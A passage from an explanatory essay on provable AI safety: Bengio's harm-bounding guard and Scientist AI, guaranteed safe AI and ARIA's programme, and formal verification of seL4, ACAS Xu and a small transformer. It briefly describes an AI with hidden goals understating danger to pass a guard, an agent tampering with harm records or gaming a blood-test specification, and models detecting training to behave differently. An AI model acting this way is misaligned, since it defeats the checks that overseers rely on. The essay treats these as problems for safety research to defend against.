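In the 2024 paper, a theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all likelier theories. The main bound is then:

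*P*(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest *P*(harm | theory *i*) among the plausible theories

This is obvious if the true theory is one of the plausible ones. The proof has to show that it probably stays among them, however long the guard goes on collecting evidence:

1. Suppose C is true. A normal test then has a 10% chance and multiplies A's odds against C by 9. An abnormal test has a 90% chance and divides them by 9. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, so on average the evidence does not favour A over C. The same is true of any other rival theory.
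2. It follows that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by 20 is at most 1 in 20.
3. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.
4. If α is less than δ times that prior, the true theory stays plausible with at least the same probability, and the bound holds for every action.

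In the example, α is 1% and the lowest prior is 20%, so the bound holds with at least 95% probability whichever theory is true. The remaining 5% allows for misleading evidence. For instance, if the valve were stuck, there would be a 1% chance of two normal tests in a row, and the guard would then wrongly allow the heating.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. As observations accumulate, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, and after enough of them the guard can rely on the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. The proof doesn't show how many observations are enough, and the result may not apply to an agent, because its own actions usually change what it observes.

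### Exploding slot machines

The researchers tested several guards in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The more paying features a machine has, the higher its average payout. The player starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from each payout. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 rounds.

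The threshold is about the average payout of the best machine in a typical game, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous. A machine whose average payout equals the threshold explodes half the time. Each guard rejects machines whose estimated chance of exploding exceeds a set limit. The results are averages over 10,000 games:

| Guard's estimate | Explosions and reward |
|---|---|
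| True probability, from knowing the hidden list | Almost no explosions at low limits, but many at a limit of 10% |
| Average over all lists | No explosions at low limits; frequent explosions at higher ones, usually with less reward than if the guard knew the list |
| Most pessimistic plausible list, α near 0 | Few explosions, but little reward because the guard rejects almost every machine |
| Most pessimistic plausible list, α near 1 | Frequent explosions; more reward up to a point, until early explosions start to reduce it |

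With α in between, the pessimistic guard did about as well as the averaging guard, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

These results are discouraging for the bound, because the proof is useful only when α is very small. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. With α that small, so many lists remain plausible that one of them nearly always predicts an explosion. When α is above about 0.001, the proof guarantees nothing. The guard's estimates were still high enough more often than the proof guaranteed, but with a large α the guard usually underestimated the danger of machines with a 50% chance of exploding.

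A limit on each action can also allow a large total risk. If every round carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds is 93%. Keeping the total below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per round. An agent that takes a million actions would need a limit of about one in 20 million per action for the same total.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

A practical guard needs trustworthy probability estimates. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose getting them from Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that fit the data, and the other, a neural network, uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. People could use the system for research or to check the actions of AI agents.

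The system treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming the sentence is true. It can then learn to explain why people lie or seek power without learning to imitate them. It keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody read its answer, so that it cannot, for example, influence an election by predicting the winner.

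Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a system. It started with 15 employees and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, as reported in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

Some of LawZero's research concerns existing models. In one experiment, its researchers disturbed the internal signals of language models as they processed a particular sentence. The models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one such disturbance, called dropout, during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained and behave differently.

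In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. LawZero published its formal argument for this in July.

### Can the predictor itself be dangerous?

A predictor with hidden goals could get a harmful plan past the guard by understating its danger. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor if developers never reward the model for the effects of its answers. Under this condition, which they call consequence invariance, the predictor can still forecast those effects, but training must not favour it for causing one outcome over another. For example, developers must not choose between two versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them.

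Their bound is:

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among randomly initialised predictors with similar levels of error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

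The proof takes only a few lines because the definitions of *C* and *R* make the result follow almost immediately. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is the hard part, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guard wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each user. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

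They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Real errors would probably be related, since a predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation might wrongly approve thousands of similar replies. The argument is more convincing for harms that require many different kinds of error.

Researchers could test the claim by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar levels of error. Finding many would refute the claim, but it could still be false if they found none.

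The definition of "dangerous" also counts only the harm expected under an ideal Bayesian calculation from the training data, so a predictor could count as safe and still cause harm that was unforeseeable from that data. The new guard also averages over theories. In the chemical plant example, it would start from 2.5% instead of 50%, so it would need a stricter limit to be as cautious as the 2024 guard.

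### Missing theories and imperfect calculations

The 2024 bound can fail if the true theory is not on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the guard considers only two theories: that it lands heads 70% of the time, and that it does so 30% of the time. The guard will keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other, no matter how many flips it sees.

Bengio's answer is to consider every theory that people can express in words, mathematics or computer code, with higher priors for shorter theories. The list is then much more likely to include the truth, but the 2024 bound becomes less useful. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. To be sure of keeping it, the guard would also have to keep a vast number of other theories, some of them absurdly pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues recognised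 in 2024 that excessive caution was an unsolved problem, and suggested letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Exact posteriors are also impossible to calculate for so many theories. Scientist AI would use neural networks to estimate them, and the 2024 bound does not cover the networks' errors. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter, because the search may miss one however long it goes on.

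They reply that more computing power brings the estimates closer to the exact values. In the meantime, the system could start with theories that human scientists have already proposed, and the guard could apply stricter limits when an estimate is uncertain. These precautions would help with ordinary errors but may not be enough against a capable agent that tries thousands of plans until it finds one whose danger the guard underestimates. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024.

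### Defining harm and adding goals

Someone must also define "harm". Bengio would write the definition in ordinary language and treat its possible meanings as competing theories, so that the guard could give weight to a worrying interpretation. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that theirs need not be perfect, because the predictor is never trained to achieve or avoid the harm, and the definition affects only what the guard blocks. A poor definition will still let some harmful actions through.

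An agent could also tamper with the record of whether harm occurred. Until someone tampers with it, the theories "harm happened" and "the record shows harm" fit the evidence equally well. The 2024 paper suggests keeping both and counting tampering itself as a harm, so that the guard can block the first attempt.

People can also turn a predictor into an agent. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always makes the move it rates highest. Similarly, a user could ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed guards, security measures and laws to prevent misuse.

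By 2026 LawZero was working on its own agents. In its design, separate code that people can inspect chooses the actions, and the predictor checks them for danger. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio that April, Bengio believes such an agent can be capable without losing the predictor's safety guarantees. The July paper does not prove this, because it covers only the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a current research topic.

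### Would a competitor use it?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. Those changes would still be expensive. The July paper says that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so a company could not convert the one it has. The paper also lists requirements for preparing the data but does not provide a finished method.

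LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor, since more accurate estimates of harm make a better guard. But a company that uses the guard must still choose how much risk to accept, and a stricter limit blocks more useful actions, as it did in the slot machine game.

A company might accept a guard that was cheap and rarely blocked anything useful, especially after an accident. OpenAI accepted costly monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. A company is much less likely to replace its agents with a system that only makes predictions, because customers pay for agents that do the work.

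Some critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing quickly and is so expensive to match. LawZero's CAN$300 million is a large sum for a nonprofit, but a small fraction of what OpenAI lost in the second quarter of 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only global coordination could solve the problem of competition. They hoped that a safer way to get many of AI's benefits would make countries more willing to agree.

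The two bounds give different answers to the four questions about a proof:

| | 2024 bound on harm | 2026 bound on dangerous predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Which system does it cover? | An ideal guard that calculates exact posteriors | A predictor trained under consequence invariance and used with a guard |
| Which property does it establish? | With a chosen probability, the guard never underestimates the chance of harm from an action | Training is unlikely to produce a predictor that adds more than a set amount of expected harm |
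| On which assumptions? | The list includes the true theory, and α is small enough compared with its prior | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error, and training does not make them much more common |
| How does anyone check those assumptions? | Researchers can compare predictions with outcomes for common accidents, but not for an unprecedented catastrophe | Researchers can search for dangerous predictors, which could refute the assumptions but not confirm them |

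## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Bengio's guard would block an action if its estimated risk were too high. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose the stricter requirement that powerful machines be physically unable to act without a proof that the action is safe. They call their plan the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

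### Code that carries its own proof

The plan starts with proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a given specification, and the computer that receives it checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. An AI could write both the program and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker. Checkers can be very simple. One for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of code.

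Like Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro would build the checker into hardware. In their example, a terrorist who wanted to use AI to create and spread a virus would need a valid safety proof to run the design software on a powerful chip, another to synthesise the DNA and another to launch the drones that spread the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

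Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the approved programs will not be neural networks, which are too messy inside to verify easily. A network would learn how to do a task, and another AI would translate what it had learned into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network's method into a short program, and the researchers proved that this program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Translating a language model would be far harder. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might have to match human intelligence before it could write down everything it knows as code, and that this could be too late.

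Their "only path" argument uses the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every possible case has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states. If no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence.

This is weaker than it sounds, because a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. Even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them one by one. An attacker might be equally unable to find the flaw in an unproven system. The theorem also covers only a mathematical description of the computer. Tegmark, Omohundro and others later acknowledged that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

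### Three parts of a guarantee

That later work is a general framework that covers several such proposals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had 17 authors, including Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its environment. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety. Where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few.
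- The specification states which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate. Ideally, people would decide this together.
- The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a hospital patient a dose of a strong painkiller every hour. The world model assumes that the patient's body removes between 10% and 30% of the drug each hour. The specification requires that the body never contain more than 10 mg. A simple program between the AI and the pump reduces any dose above 1 mg to 1 mg.

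The proof takes two steps. The patient starts with at most 10 mg. If the body contains at most 10 mg at a given hour, it contains at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 mg after the next dose. The amount therefore never exceeds 10 mg, whatever the AI does and however long the treatment lasts. The proof requires no knowledge of how the AI works and very little knowledge of the human body.

It can still fail to protect the patient, because an error can enter at several points:

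| Source of the error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The patient's kidneys are failing, and the body removes only 5% an hour | At the maximum dose, the amount passes 10 mg at the 14th dose and approaches 20 mg |
| Starting measurement | Nobody recorded an earlier injection of 15 mg | The amount is above the limit from the start |
| Specification | The patient has also taken a sleeping pill, which makes 8 mg dangerous | The system meets its specification, but the patient may stop breathing |
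| Match between proof and device | A worn motor delivers 10% more than the program orders | The amount can approach 11 mg |

The designers could include failing kidneys in the world model and lower the maximum dose to 0.5 mg. But in a patient whose body removes 30% of the drug an hour, the drug would then never build up to more than about 1.7 mg, compared with 3.3 mg before. If the drug relieves pain only above 3 mg, the safer pump would be useless to that patient. A more conservative model makes the guarantee more reliable but often makes the AI less useful.

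### Proofs, probabilities and limits

A guarantee can be a probability bound, which is weaker than a proof that harm never happens. For example, if doctors know that at most one patient in 1,000 removes less than 10% of the drug an hour, and the other assumptions hold, the chance of an overdose is at most 0.1%.

Such a bound may be too hard to calculate for a more complicated world model. The verifier could instead simulate randomly chosen patients. As the number of simulations grows, the share of patients who get an overdose approaches the model's probability of an overdose. This guarantee is asymptotic, so by itself it doesn't show how close the estimate is after a given number of simulations. Statistical methods can sometimes bound the error. For example, if 3,000 independently simulated patients all avoid an overdose, the designers can be 95% confident that the model's probability of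 an overdose is below about 0.1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank different versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part and range of levels | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0–5 | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
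| Specification, 0–7 | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: formal logic in which neural networks define some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier, 0–10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: sampling that would eventually cover every possible input | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The pump has a level 10 verifier, because anyone can follow the proof. Its world model is at level 3 if experts have audited it. Its specification is also at level 3, the level for handwritten rules about limited properties. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level in one part cannot make up for a low level in another, so a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

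Small errors in a world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the pump's model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong each hour, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.3% over three days but only 42% over a year.

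They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong. If a blood test showed more of the drug than the model allowed, a simpler backup controller could take over. Renewing the approval every three days would help only if someone checked the model each time, because otherwise the risk would add up as before.

### The British test and its changes of direction

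The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework, was its first director. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

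The programme had three technical areas, all of which have changed:

| Area | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs | Larger budget and broader aims, including tools for large teams of AI agents |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a nonprofit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled |
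| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Cybersecurity |

Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning area in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected ordinary AI development to soon provide many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

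ARIA next cut back the applications area. Nine teams had started work on it, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish but cancelled a second phase, in which AI would have helped run physical systems. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. Developers were releasing powerful models without waiting for a gatekeeper, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

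Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, took over as director (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). In her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that is harder to attack.

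By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals offered each team building verified software £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

Results from physical applications are still preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. This work lays the groundwork for a guarantee, but it doesn't show that one would hold in a working supply chain. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

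Rapid progress in AI made proofs easier to produce, so ARIA no longer needed to train its own AI to write them, but it also left less time to reach agreement on gatekeepers. The programme has therefore moved from guaranteeing that powerful AI is safe towards protecting other systems from it, although the project on containing agents still serves the original aim.

Public funding also addresses part of the competition problem. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the first specifications and verification tools to be expensive, but think checking each later system could be cheap. A single company has little reason to pay for tools that its rivals can also use, whereas ARIA can pay for them and publish them. Strict limits would still make each product less effective, as with the pump's weaker pain relief.

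Ammann expects that as AI does more of the work of finding proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

### What verifiable world models can do

In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call for research on three parts of guaranteed safety by design: AI that writes programs together with proofs, world models with formal guarantees, and ways to combine proofs about components into a proof about the whole system. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took part in the conference that led to the document.

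The document distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The pump that ignores sleeping pills passes verification but fails validation. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described methods for quantitative guarantees as neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

Researchers have made some progress on world models that an AI learns from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) cites studies in which a learned model's "abstraction error", the gap between the model and the environment it simplifies, could be measured. This measurement can turn a predicted risk into an upper limit on the true risk. Suppose a warehouse robot's model predicts a 1% risk of collision on a 50-step delivery. If its predicted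 probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step, the true risk is at most 1% + 50 × 0.1% = 6%.

The bound holds only if the error is that small everywhere the robot goes. In Delgrange's example, a robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier must detect that the robot has too little experience there and withhold certification of the route. Existing estimates of abstraction error often assume that the robot has already explored everything, or that the places it visits will not change.

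A more cautious method keeps every world model that fits the data and changes the robot's behaviour only if all of them predict an improvement. This works for small problems but needs a lot of data, and nobody has scaled it to general environments. Delgrange also proposes that a language model write new world models as short programs, and that a verifier check them and return counterexamples. His paper is a research agenda, so it does not test whether the whole process works.

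An accurate world model can still be unsafe to plan with. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that planning can favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. Suppose a robot must choose among 100 routes that each carry a 5% risk, and the model's estimates average 5% but range from 1% to 9%. If the robot picks the route with the lowest estimate, the model will predict a 1% risk when the actual risk is 5%. Errors can also come from the robot's sensors, memory or choice of plan, from delays in carrying out the plan, or from later updates to the model.

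### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He thinks existing formal models describe the physical world too roughly. For instance, engineers verified software for the rover that landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

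Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting measurements. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about a million times as much.

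A critical comment published with Dickson's essay replies that restricting a DNA synthesiser doesn't require simulating a human body, because the machine could have a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this narrow guarantee, but they also propose a broader one, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the broad guarantee but mostly doesn't apply to the narrow one.

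For the narrow version, the specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would show that the machine rejects every order that matches the list. This requires almost no model of biology. The guarantee would be valuable because it would reliably block known threats. But a newly designed pathogen would not be on the list, and more capable AI could increase the danger from new pathogens.

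Narrow, conservative models seem to be enough when a device, such as the pump, can do only a few kinds of things and a simple limit on them prevents the harm. A general-purpose AI agent doesn't meet these conditions, because it can write messages and programs, buy things and hire people, and the harm depends on how the rest of the world responds.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including many possible human responses in the world model and requiring safety under all of them. This works if the safety limit holds whatever people do. For a chatbot, though, the model would have to include a reader who responds to a harmless message by hurting someone. If the verifier counted that as harm from the chatbot, it could approve almost nothing. The designers would have to exclude some human responses to make the chatbot useful, and they might exclude one that matters.

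Narrow proofs could still limit what a general-purpose agent can reach. The protected chips and laboratories that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would do this without a proof about the agent's intentions. But this would protect only the equipment people had thought to secure, and an agent might still persuade someone to act for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take over the world would need to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. An AI could understand one company's computer network well enough to attack it without having a reliable model of society. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason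 to write the assumptions down, though they could still be false.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with building the models before it became superintelligent, although he expected it to help with proofs. AI has since advanced much faster than ARIA expected, so his timetable now looks less reliable. Better AI could design models and experiments more quickly, but someone would still have to take the measurements.

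Specifications have a similar problem, because many harms have no precise definition and designers often use something easier to measure. Suppose the pump's specification required only that an hourly blood test never show more than 10 mg. An AI could satisfy it while giving a large dose just after each test, as long as enough of the drug wore off before the next one. To reduce this danger, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using conservative rules, combining several specifications, and having AI search for cases where two proposed specifications give different results. These methods can find many mistakes but cannot show that none remain.

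Some supporters of formal verification also want more modest claims. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes the method and wants it in a varied research portfolio, but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers "substantially over-claim". Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio, in which ordinary testing continues while researchers work on stronger guarantees.

The four questions about a proof have these answers for guaranteed safe AI:

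- Which system does it cover? The AI together with the software and hardware that limit its actions. The AI can remain a black box if those limits are enough, as they are for the pump.
- Which property does it establish? The system meets its specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability. An asymptotic guarantee establishes only that the estimate of the risk becomes accurate with enough computation.
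- On which assumptions? The world model includes every relevant way to cause harm, the starting measurements are right, the real device matches the one in the proof, and the specification captures the harm that people want to prevent.
- How does anyone check those assumptions? For a pump, hospitals can use clinical trials, blood tests and inspections. For an agent that can affect a whole society, nobody has a comparable set of tests.

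## What has been proved about real software and neural networks

Researchers have also verified real systems, with proofs far longer than the two-step proof for the invented hospital pump. The best-known case in software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can compromise every program on the machine.

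### An operating-system kernel

seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code always behaves as its specification requires. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a detailed design, and the C code itself. They showed that every step the C code can take matches a step in the design, and that every step in the design matches one in the specification. It follows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and that no program can take it over by sending it malformed requests.

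Much of the work went into conditions that every operation must preserve, like "if the motor is running, the doors are locked" in the lift. The kernel needed more than 150 of them. One is that any reference the kernel might follow points to an object of the right type.

Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of the 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 lines for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages. Verifying the C code exposed 144 defects, after ordinary use had exposed 16. An optimised version of the kernel, which the team had not yet verified in 2009, was nearly as fast as a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code, passing a message in 224 processor cycles compared with 206.

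The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the compiler that translates C into machine code, the assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access which data. The proofs still do not cover timing. If two programs share a cache, one may be able to work out the other's secrets from how long its own operations take, even though the kernel never passes it any data. The seL4 project still tests the kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

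The proof holds for any program that might run on the kernel, including a malicious one. The kernel could therefore restrict an AI agent to the permissions its operators gave it, even if nobody understood the agent, but it could not ensure that those permissions were wise.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Klein and colleagues proved that every request to the kernel eventually finishes. This is consistent with Turing's result, which rules out only a general procedure that can tell whether any program finishes. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result by proving that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

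Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never sends an email". To find out whether a calculation ever finishes, they could write a program that runs the calculation and then sends an email. This program sends an email only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether it finishes. Turing's result rules this out, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single checker that correctly judges every program. A checker that is never wrong but sometimes gives up is still possible. People can also write a particular program together with its proof, as the seL4 team did. They chose designs that made the proof easier, such as running the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off. A computer that runs only programs with valid proofs is also possible, but it would reject some safe programs because nobody had found a proof for them.

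The theorem is not an obstacle for a single pass through a neural network, because the network does a fixed number of calculations and stops. The problem is the amount of computation needed to cover every input.

### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might have been too big for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left, turn strongly left, turn weakly right, or turn strongly right.

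A neural network's inputs can take any value within a range, so no finite set of tests can cover them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Each network they tested has 300 on-off units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (on) or outputs zero if it is not (off). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network's output is a linear formula of its inputs.

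A two-unit network adapted from their paper shows how the proof works. The input *x* lies between −1 and 1. Unit A receives *x*, unit B receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. The claim is that the sum never exceeds 1.

1. Consider each unit separately. Each outputs at most 1, so the result is at most 2. That is true but too weak.
2. Suppose A is on. Then *x* is positive, B is off and the result is *x*, which is at most 1.
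3. Suppose A is off. Then *x* is zero or negative and the result is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Two cases are enough for infinitely many inputs, but with 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would break the property, letting units temporarily violate the on-off rule before repairing them. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become extremely slow as networks grow.

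The researchers ran 171 checks of ten properties. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. For example, Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is directly ahead in the situations the property describes. All but one of the counterexamples concerned a single property, that "carry on" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The researchers judged these violations acceptable because the networks are designed to prefer repeating their previous advice. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its answers are not completely certain.

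A bigger limitation is that each property covers only one piece of advice. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how the drone responds to it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the complete system keeps aircraft apart. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Their method usually took less than a minute to find cases in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same height. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back.

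They did prove safety for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, provided that the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The original system failed at 964 feet per second. Random testing would have been a poor substitute because it rarely found near-collisions when the aircraft were also changing height relative to each other. Fewer than one in ten batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained even one.

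So the earlier proofs were right about the properties they covered, but those properties did not add up to avoiding collisions.

### A small transformer

A verifier like Reluplex works without an explanation of how the network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The network has only 8,320 parameters, the numbers set by training. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, all equally likely.

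By examining the parameters, they worked out that the network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the one just below it. It then copies whatever it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can check only sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst possible order. Further shortcuts use more of the explanation:

| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
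|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified sequences | 34 million | 95% |
| Also use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70% |

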